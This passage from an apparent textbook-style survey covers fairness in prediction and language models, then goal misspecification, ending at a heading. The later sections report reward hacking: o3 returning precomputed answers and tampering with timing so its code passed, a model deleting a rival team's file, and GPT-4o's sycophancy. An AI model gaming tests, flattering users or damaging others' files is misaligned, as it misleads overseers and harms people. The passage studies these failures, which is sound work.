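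To call a difference unfair, we therefore need both a measurement and an argument about what people are owed. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a paper on tools that predict reoffending, describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Much of the disagreement below is between people who accept the same numbers but draw different conclusions from them.

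Unfair bias can affect what people get, such as jobs and loans, or how a model portrays them. Auditors compare selection rates to look for unequal allocation, but they have to examine the model's language to find stereotypes. A system may pass one test and fail the other.

### Where biased predictions come from

A common source of biased predictions is a training or test sample in which some groups hardly appear. The best-known demonstration is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified a person's gender from a photograph. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by skin type. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while no program misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In two existing test sets for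 face analysis, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a developer who relied on such sets could easily have missed the problem.

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' products a little over a year after the original audit and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. But Amazon's program, which the original audit had left out, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. The US standards institute NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019. Many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and Black faces as for white ones, though some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap for Asian faces. That exception suggests that training data were at least part of the cause.

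A larger sample doesn't help if the labels reflect past discrimination. Tools that predict reoffending usually learn from arrests, because nobody has a record of every crime. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents are more likely to be arrested for the same conduct, and the model learns to rate them as more dangerous. A US health algorithm that used spending as a proxy for medical need had a similar fault.

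Outcomes are also harder to predict for some groups, perhaps because the available data are less informative about them. A cautious model gives people in these groups scores close to the average. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that they are then likely to be under-represented when an organisation selects the people with the highest scores. If a clinic offers extra care to the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk, it may pass over a group that is just as ill but whose illness the model predicts poorly.

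Finally, the harm the same score can do depends on how it is used. Chouldechova contrasts tools that inform sentencing with a federal tool that helps probation officers direct efforts to reduce risk. A person wrongly rated high-risk might be imprisoned if the score informs sentencing, but might only have to attend an unnecessary course if it guides probation.

### Three definitions of equal treatment

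Let $Y = 1$ if the event of interest, such as a new arrest, happens, and $Y = 0$ if it doesn't. Let $S$ be the model's score for a person and $G$ the person's group, $a$ or $b$. Let $\hat{Y} = 1$ if the score is high enough for the system to flag the person, and $\hat{Y} = 0$ if it isn't.

**Demographic parity** requires the system to flag the same share of each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b).$$

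Demographic parity, which requires a model to flag the same share of each group, ignores whether the flags are correct. An employer could satisfy it by selecting the same share of men and women, but choosing carefully among the men and at random among the women. A perfect predictor would violate it whenever the predicted event is more common in one group.

**Equalised odds** requires equal error rates. Among people with the same actual outcome, the chance of a flag must not depend on the group:

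$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=b) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

**Calibration** requires a score to mean the same thing in each group. Of the people who score 7 out of 10, the same proportion should turn out to have $Y=1$ whichever group they belong to:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=a) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=b) \quad \text{for every score } s.$$

The version of calibration for yes-or-no flags is predictive parity, or equal predictive value, which replaces $S=s$ with $\hat{Y}=1$. Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity, because two groups' scores may be distributed differently above the cut-off.

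Equalised odds compares how often the system flagged people from different groups who acted the same way. Predictive parity looks similar, but it compares how flagged people from different groups acted.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a program, sold by Northpointe, that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which concluded that the program was biased against Black people. The reporters had obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reported that the program's accuracy was 61% for reoffending in general. Of the defendants it predicted would commit a violent crime, only 20% did.

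COMPAS's mistakes also differed by race, so it clearly failed equalised odds. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to be rated high-risk, and among those who did, white people were nearly twice as likely as Black people to be rated low-risk.

In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally" rejected the finding of racial bias, arguing that a high-risk rating predicted reoffending about equally well for Black and white defendants, a property called predictive parity. The company also objected that ProPublica had counted medium scores as high. ProPublica answered in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the gap in false positives was starker at the cut-off Northpointe preferred. Chouldechova used the same data on 6,150 defendants and found large gaps at either cut-off. She also found that the scores were approximately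 calibrated, so both sides had described the program correctly.

### Why the criteria conflict

The two findings are connected by arithmetic. Take one group of $N$ defendants and define four quantities:

- $p$ is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- $FNR$, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk.
- $FPR$, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk.
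- $PPV$, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend.

There are $pN$ reoffenders, and the tool correctly flags $TP = pN(1-FNR)$ of them. If it also flags $FP$ people who don't reoffend, then $PPV = TP/(TP+FP)$, which rearranges to

$$FP = TP \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV}.$$

Dividing by the number of non-reoffenders, $(1-p)N$, gives Chouldechova's formula:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR).$$

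If two groups have the same $PPV$ and the same $FNR$ but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose $PPV$ is 70% and $FNR$ is 30% in both. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 50%, the tool flags 350 of the 500 reoffenders. For those 350 to make up 70% of all flags, it must also flag 150 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 30%. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 25%, it flags 175 of the 250 reoffenders and 75 of the 750 others, a rate of 10%. People who don't reoffend are three times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, although from a judge's point of view the tool is equally reliable for both.

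In the Broward data, the base rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal $PPV$ and equal $FNR$, the formula gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was higher, mainly because the tool also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

ProPublica overlooked this arithmetic in one of its replies. It divided the chance that a reoffender is flagged by the chance that a non-reoffender is flagged, and found that this likelihood ratio was lower for Black defendants. It concluded that, among defendants with higher scores, white defendants were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants. The conclusion doesn't follow from the ratios, which are 2.3 and 7 in the example above even though flagged people in both groups reoffend at the same 70% rate.

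Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They asked for calibration within each group, the same average score for everyone who reoffends, and the same average score for everyone who doesn't. The core of the proof is short. Let $x$ be the average score of non-reoffenders and $y$ that of reoffenders, each the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

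$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y).$$

If two groups have different values of $p$, this can hold for both only if $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, meaning the tool predicts perfectly. All three conditions can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to human judges as much as to software.

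### Ways around the result

Nobody disputes the mathematics, but people can avoid the conflict by rejecting one of its premises or giving up one of the criteria.

Better prediction narrows the gap. If $PPV$ rose to 95% and $FNR$ fell to 5%, the false positive rates in the example would be 5% and 1.7%. One would still be three times the other, but far fewer people would be wrongly flagged in either group. However, reoffending is hard to predict, and COMPAS is far less accurate than this.

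Others give up equal error rates and consider a tool fair if it applies the same standard of risk to everybody. A commentary reproduced in the AI Incident Database calls ProPublica's comparison of false positive rates "dangerously misleading". One reason to distrust such comparisons is that they depend on who else is in the group. Suppose police began arresting another 500 harmless people from the group with the 50% base rate, and the tool rated them all low-risk. The group's false positive rate would fall from 30% to 15% (150 out of 1,000), although nobody's score had changed.

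ProPublica replied that a score might be unbiased from the judge's point of view but biased from the defendant's. A judge wants to know how likely a flagged person is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely he is to be flagged anyway. In Broward County, that likelihood depended heavily on the defendant's race.

The base rates are also open to challenge because they come from arrests. If police arrest Black offenders more readily than white ones, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and COMPAS could be well calibrated to arrests but not to crime. This seems the most serious objection to Northpointe's defence, but the Broward data can't settle it because they omit crimes that led to no charge.

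A court could also respond to high scores with help with housing or drug treatment instead of detention. Unequal false positive rates would then do much less harm. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately don't recommend one criterion over another. The choice depends on which mistakes do the most harm, and a developer can't determine that from the data.

### Dialect prejudice in language models

Language models can be prejudiced against people because of how they write. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge the same message in two dialects. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and translated them into standard American English, pairing "I be so happy when I wake up" with "I am so happy when I wake up", for example. They also used unpaired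 tweets in each dialect. Twelve versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, then made predictions about the writers from prompts that never mentioned race.

The models attached adjectives such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty" to speakers of African American English. These associations were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933. The models also matched those speakers to less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where a tweet was the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When the defendant was a murderer, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These figures show a prejudice, but they don't measure how often it would change a verdict, because no court works this way.

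When the prompts named African Americans, the models' descriptions were mostly positive. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which, unlike GPT-3, was trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the descriptions rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the prompts named African Americans, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 when they used dialect instead. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback. But it does show that improvement when race is named doesn't guarantee improvement when only dialect suggests it.

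Later work helps explain why. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that the reward models used in RLHF often scored standard English higher than African American English, and matched human preferences about 4% less often on texts in the dialect. Training with such a reward model could strengthen the prejudice.

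Newer models show this bias too. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on short texts written in both dialects. All 19 were less likely to call the author hireable when the text was in African American English, by 31 percentage points on average, and 18 were more likely to call the text toxic. The test used only 35 pairs of texts, which the researcher built by applying listed grammatical features, so the gaps may differ in size in ordinary writing. But their direction hardly varied across the models, which came from nine organisations.

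Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found larger gaps between dialects when a model rated two tweets together than when it rated each alone. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by about half. Recruiters often want rankings, and testing one text at a time may underestimate the bias in them. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), however, found little difference by dialect when three models assigned jobs, but it used only 15 pairs of sentences, and the models still inferred a poorer background from African American English.

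### Hiring and lending tests

Economists have long tested employers by sending matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In one experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). Researchers now run the same kind of test on language models.

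In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of identical profiles for 6,006 real job advertisements and asked whether to call each candidate. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black ones, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

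Such tests are much simpler than real recruitment. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first repeated simple tests in which the prompt warned against discrimination, and found almost no bias. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning did not reveal this bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its explanations never mentioned either.

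Newer models do not always favour women and minorities. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history but different names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words. They had five models estimate a suitable salary, and all five gave men higher estimates on average, by 1% to 2.8%. Part of the gap came from the descriptions, since male versions contained words such as "decisive" and female versions words such as "empathetic". When the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions, the male name and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one acting as a senior expert.

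A test of mortgage lending found larger gaps than any of these hiring tests. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. Each model saw every application twice, once as recorded and once with the details of a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area, with the applicant's finances unchanged. Three models rejected the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. Llama 3.1 8B had the widest gap, rejecting 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York but 34.0% of the same applications with a white neighbourhood.

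The fourth model, Mistral 7B, approved the two versions at almost the same rate. But when it rejected both, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version, a difference that an audit of approval rates alone would have missed. Lenders tell applicants why they were rejected, so a longer list of reasons can make it harder to fix an application and try again.

| Test | Signal of identity | Decision | Result |
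|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Call for interview | 2023 model favours white names; later ones show no gap or favour Black names |
| Karvonen and Marks | Name or college, with realistic company details | Invite to interview | Up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates |
| Törnberg | Name | Is the person hireable? | All 19 models favour Black and Arab names |
| Törnberg | Dialect | Is the person hireable? | All 19 models favour standard English |
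| Keita and colleagues | Name, pronouns and wording | Salary estimate | 1% to 2.8% higher for men |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Neighbourhood | Approve a mortgage | Up to 20.6 points against minority neighbourhoods |

Llama 3.1 8B appears in three of these studies. It had the strongest preference for Black names in Gao and colleagues' hiring test and the largest gap against minority neighbourhoods in the mortgage test, and Kondapally and colleagues found that it rated African American English as less intelligent and less polite. Whether this model is biased for or against Black people therefore depends on the test. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that is easiest to check, a lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily", but not bias in response to less visible signals. This explanation fits the results well, though none of these studies examined how developers had trained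 the models. The studies also don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

### Remedies and what they cost

#### Changing the data

A developer can give some training examples more weight. Suppose a company's records cover 50 men, of whom it hired 30, and 50 women, of whom it hired 10. The overall hiring rate is 40%, so if hiring had been independent of gender there would be 20 hires in each group. A standard method gives each example the weight

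$$w(g, y) = \frac{P(G=g)\,P(Y=y)}{P(G=g,\, Y=y)},$$

which is the expected frequency of that combination divided by its actual frequency. Each hired woman then counts twice and each hired man two-thirds, and the weighted hiring rate is 40% for both.

Reweighting requires little computation and works with almost any training method, but it treats the whole gap as discrimination. If the men did have more relevant experience, the weights distort accurate data. Reweighting also doesn't correct for labels that mean different things in different groups, such as arrests.

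#### Constraints during training

A developer can also add a penalty for unequal treatment to the training objective:

$$\text{minimise} \quad L(\theta) + \lambda \, |\Delta(\theta)|,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L$ is the ordinary prediction error, $\Delta$ is the gap between groups on the chosen criterion, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to close it. The impossibility result still applies, so the developer has to choose which gap to penalise. The method also needs to know people's groups during training, and a model that meets the constraint on its training data may not meet it elsewhere.

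Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give a tweet in African American English the same ratings as its standard English translation. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap between the two versions' ratings shrank for about half of the 12 traits and grew for others, including intelligence. When it rated both versions together, which it had not been trained to do, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

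#### Separate thresholds

After training, an operator can use different cut-offs for different groups without changing the model. In the reoffending example, a higher cut-off for the group with the 50% base rate could bring its false positive rate down to 10%. This is easy to do and directly controls the chosen rate. But the higher cut-off would also miss more reoffenders, and two people with the same score could get different decisions because of their group. Since 1991, US law has barred employers from using different cut-offs on job-related tests by race, sex or religion.

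#### Prompts and internal edits

The simplest remedy for a language model is an instruction not to discriminate. This works well in simple tests, but Karvonen and Marks found large gaps despite four different anti-bias instructions. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly told their mortgage models that the make-up of the neighbourhood must not influence the decision, but this did not consistently narrow the gaps and sometimes widened them. The instructions also made the models more unequal in how often they gave "Other" as a reason, which an applicant can hardly contest.

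Removing names from a résumé helps only if nothing else reveals the person's background. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates who mentioned Howard University or Morehouse College, which have mostly Black students.

They therefore edited the model's internal activity. They ran the model on texts about Black and white people, averaged the activity for each group, and took the difference between the averages as a direction $u$ of length 1. They did the same for gender. While the model reads a résumé, the program replaces its internal state $v$ by

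$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u\rangle - b\big)\,u,$$

where $\langle v, u\rangle$ measures how far $v$ points along $u$, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. After the change, every candidate is at the midpoint, so this direction no longer tells the model anything about race.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked for college names, although the researchers had found the direction using explicit signals of race. Scores on the MMLU exam questions, a measure of general ability, fell by less than half a point for two models but by 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. The method needs access to a model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't apply it. The experiments covered only Black and white, male and female candidates, and most left out the detailed job descriptions that a real screening system would use. The edit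 is the most promising remedy here for language models, but nobody has yet shown that it works in an actual hiring process.

### Audits and law

*Mobley v. Workday* may decide how far a software supplier is responsible for biased hiring. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse a wider class action, describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday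 Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, which is a test of demographic parity. The rule covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so an audit would miss the bias of the hypothetical hiring assistant described earlier, which shortlisted older applicants half as often as younger ones. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found enforcement of the rule ineffective, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

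Colorado passed a law against "algorithmic discrimination" in 2024 but repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). The new law starts on 1 January 2027 and puts more weight on the outcomes that systems produce, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). Its enforcement is uncertain. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that xAI's lawsuit against the old law had led to a suspension of enforcement. Business and consumer groups still disagree about the detailed rules. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months to comply (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026), while the privacy group EPIC and its allies asked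 for stronger rules.

The European Union's AI Act treats recruitment systems as high-risk and will require their providers to manage risks such as bias. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the meantime, ordinary discrimination law applies in Europe and the United States.

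### Is correcting a disparity itself a bias?

Critics of fairness measures argue that they replace one form of discrimination with another. If an employer lowers the cut-off for one group, someone outside it loses out on a job because of race or sex. Corrections can also make a model less truthful. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people after it had drawn German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian. The Trump administration has taken up the critics' argument. In April 2025 the president told federal agencies to give low priority to rules against disparate impact, which is harm to a group from a practice that looks neutral. In July 2026 the administration issued a proposal against state AI laws, and the proposal named Colorado's (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

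Supporters of correction reply that a model trained on a discriminatory record isn't neutral. If a company has turned away qualified women for years, a model trained on its uncorrected data continues that practice. Some corrections also remove a penalty without favouring anyone, such as training a model to give the same rating to tweets that have the same meaning but use different dialects.

Defenders and critics of fairness measures disagree less than they seem to. When two applications differ only in a name, a gap in either direction is unjustified, and Gao and colleagues say as much about the newer models' preference for Black names. Neither side has reason to excuse that preference or the mortgage results. They still disagree about groups whose recorded qualifications or arrests differ. If those records are unfair, treating the records equally is not the same as treating the people equally.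 How unfair the records are is a factual question that has to be answered case by case.

Researchers have also applied matched pairs to politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts, such as requests to argue for and against the same policy. A model then compared the two answers for depth, quality of argument and willingness to help. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in 95% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the judge, so small differences between the scores mean little.

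Matched prompts suit questions of value, such as whether taxes should rise. They work less well when one side relies on a false claim, because a model that defended both sides equally well would mislead its users. A tester therefore has to decide which questions are open before measuring balance, and people with different politics will disagree about which ones are.

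## Goal misspecification: when the objective misses the intention

To train a model to pursue an aim, such as treating groups fairly, a developer has to express that aim as a formula, and the model learns whatever the formula rewards. The goal is misspecified when the formula rewards something other than what the developer intended.

### The boat race and its lookalikes

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent, a model that takes actions in an environment, to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Clark and Amodei (2016) explain in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* that they wanted the agent to win races, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more than human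 players on average.

In the earlier notation, the points were the proxy $P$ and winning was the intended value $V$. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming. Anthropic uses "specification gaming" for both the boat's behaviour and sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear.

An agent that fails for lack of skill, such as one that can't steer, does badly on points as well as in races, and it improves with practice. The circling boat steered well, and practice only made it better at circling.

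In misuse, a person wants the harmful result. If a fraudster asks a chatbot for a convincing scam letter and gets one, the model has done what its user intended, even if its developers wanted it to refuse.

Goal misgeneralisation is the failure hardest to tell apart from misspecification. The objective is right, but the model learns a different goal that happens to fit the training data. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, and when experimenters moved the coin, it often ran straight past. Training on levels with coins in different places would have corrected this, whereas training the boat on more race courses would not have corrected its behaviour under the same scoring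 rule. The goal a model learns in such cases seems to depend on which features stand out. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports on more than 100 training sequences, with agents tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments, where salient features drove their behaviour.

Researchers don't always make this distinction in the same way. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a program that learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from, and calls this reward hacking. As defined here, it is misgeneralisation, because the program's objective was to match the diagnoses, which is what its designers wanted, and it failed when scans came from unfamiliar hospitals.

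An objective can also miss the intention by leaving something out. In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code and rewarded them for passing tests. The prompts included background information, for instance that a developer feared for his career because another team had built a better model. In one example, the model slipped a command into its code that deleted the other team's file. When the prompts gave only background information and no hint about what to do, Llama 3.1 8B did something harmful at least once during training for 74% of them. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking because deleting the file earned no extra reward. It is still misspecification, because the developers cared about other people's files and the objective gave them no weight, just as the objective of the robot that knocked over a vase on its way to a box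 gave no weight to the vase.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimise at all. Call a rule for choosing actions a policy, $\pi$. Let $J_P(\pi)$ be the total proxy reward that the policy earns on average and $J_V(\pi)$ the total it would earn under the reward its designers really want. The pair of rewards is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

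$$J_P(\pi') > J_P(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_V(\pi') < J_V(\pi).$$

A proxy is hackable if some change in behaviour raises its score but makes the real result worse. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a designer can let a model optimise it without worrying that a higher score will mean a worse result.

Unhackable proxies are very rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set includes every policy, including those that choose actions at random in any proportions, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or be trivial, meaning that one of the two rewards gives every policy the same total. To see why, let the vector $x$ list how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Both totals are then linear in $x$, $J_P = p \cdot x$ and $J_V = v \cdot x$, with $p$ and $v$ fixed. A small change $\delta$ in behaviour changes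 them by $p \cdot \delta$ and $v \cdot \delta$. Unless $p$ and $v$ point in the same direction or one of them is zero (ignoring changes that no policy can make), some $\delta$ raises $J_P$ and lowers $J_V$.

A proxy can be hackable in the theorem's sense and still do little harm. In an invented example, a cleaning robot's owners value a minute of cleaning under the bed as much as a minute on the open floor, but its dirt sensor works less well under the bed, so the proxy gives minutes there a weight of 0.9. If the robot swaps ten minutes under the bed for nine and a half on the open floor and idles for the remaining thirty seconds, its score rises by $9.5 - 9 = 0.5$ while the real value falls by $10 - 9.5 = 0.5$. The proxy is hackable, but the owners lose only half a minute of cleaning. If the robot maximised the proxy, it would clean the open floor all day, which the owners value as much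 as any other full day of cleaning. Hackability shows that the proxy and the real value can conflict, but how bad the conflict gets depends on the proxy and on how hard the model optimises it.

Restricting the set of available policies can also help. Skalse and colleagues showed that non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies. A model that writes arbitrary computer code has far more ways to behave unexpectedly than a thermostat with three settings.

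### How over-optimisation sets in

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the damage grows as a model is optimised further against a proxy reward. Asking people to judge millions of answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments and used these as proxies. They could then optimise against a proxy for as long as they liked and measure the "true" reward at every stage.

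One way to optimise is best-of-$n$ selection, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As $n$ grew, the proxy score went on rising, but the true reward rose, levelled off and could then fall. A simple curve fitted the results:

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

Here $R$ is the gain in true reward over the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new system's output has moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over the new system's outputs, of the logarithm of the factor by which each output has become more probable. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is at most about $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, the value the researchers used.

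The slope of the curve is $a - 2bd$, so with the illustrative values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the reward peaks at $d = a/2b = 2$. It falls back to zero at $d = a/b = 4$.

| Answers to choose from ($n$) | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

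Using the reward model to choose the best of six answers brings three-quarters of the possible gain, and choosing from 22,000 is no better than choosing from six. With more than 24 million to choose from, the selected answers would be worse than unselected ones, even though the reward model would score them higher than ever. This is because selection favours both good answers and overrated ones. Once the easy improvements run out, a higher score is more likely to come from the reward model's mistakes.

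Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, held up better in the experiments. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve, $R = d(a - b \ln d)$, with the same rise and fall. That general shape has lasted better than the specific numbers, which were fitted to results from models that are small by today's standards, with a model in place of human judges. The formulas are therefore not a sound basis for predicting when a current chatbot will pass its peak.

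### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model praised poor ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The company later acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes the problem mainly to the reward. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users click thumbs-up when an answer pleases them, and agreeable answers often please them more than correct ones.

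The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. In a trial, a sample of users preferred the new version, but a user trial measures approval, so it could hardly expose a model that had learned to produce answers that users approve of. OpenAI's standard tests also looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model on the basis of the test and trial results. It later called this the wrong decision.

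OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the new signal, so its explanation remains a plausible hypothesis. The explanation fits the pattern that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found, because the update did better on the measure but worse on what it was meant to measure.

### Agents that cheat on their tasks

Chatbots are rewarded when a judge rates their answers highly, but agents that write and run code are often rewarded when a program passes an automatic test. These agents can change the program and sometimes the test itself.

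METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 often cheated on tasks. When asked to make a calculation run faster, the model found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that its code appeared fast. It cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks but in under 1% on another. METR thought the rates differed because models could see the whole scoring program in the first set.

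Asking o3 not to cheat did little to stop it. In METR's figures, which Rogero reproduces, the model cheated in 80% of runs on one task. The rate stayed at 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat" and rose to 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended. An appeal to Alzheimer's research lowered it only to 70%. The model understood what people wanted, since it answered no every time METR asked whether a cheating solution matched the user's intentions.

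#### Siding with the grader

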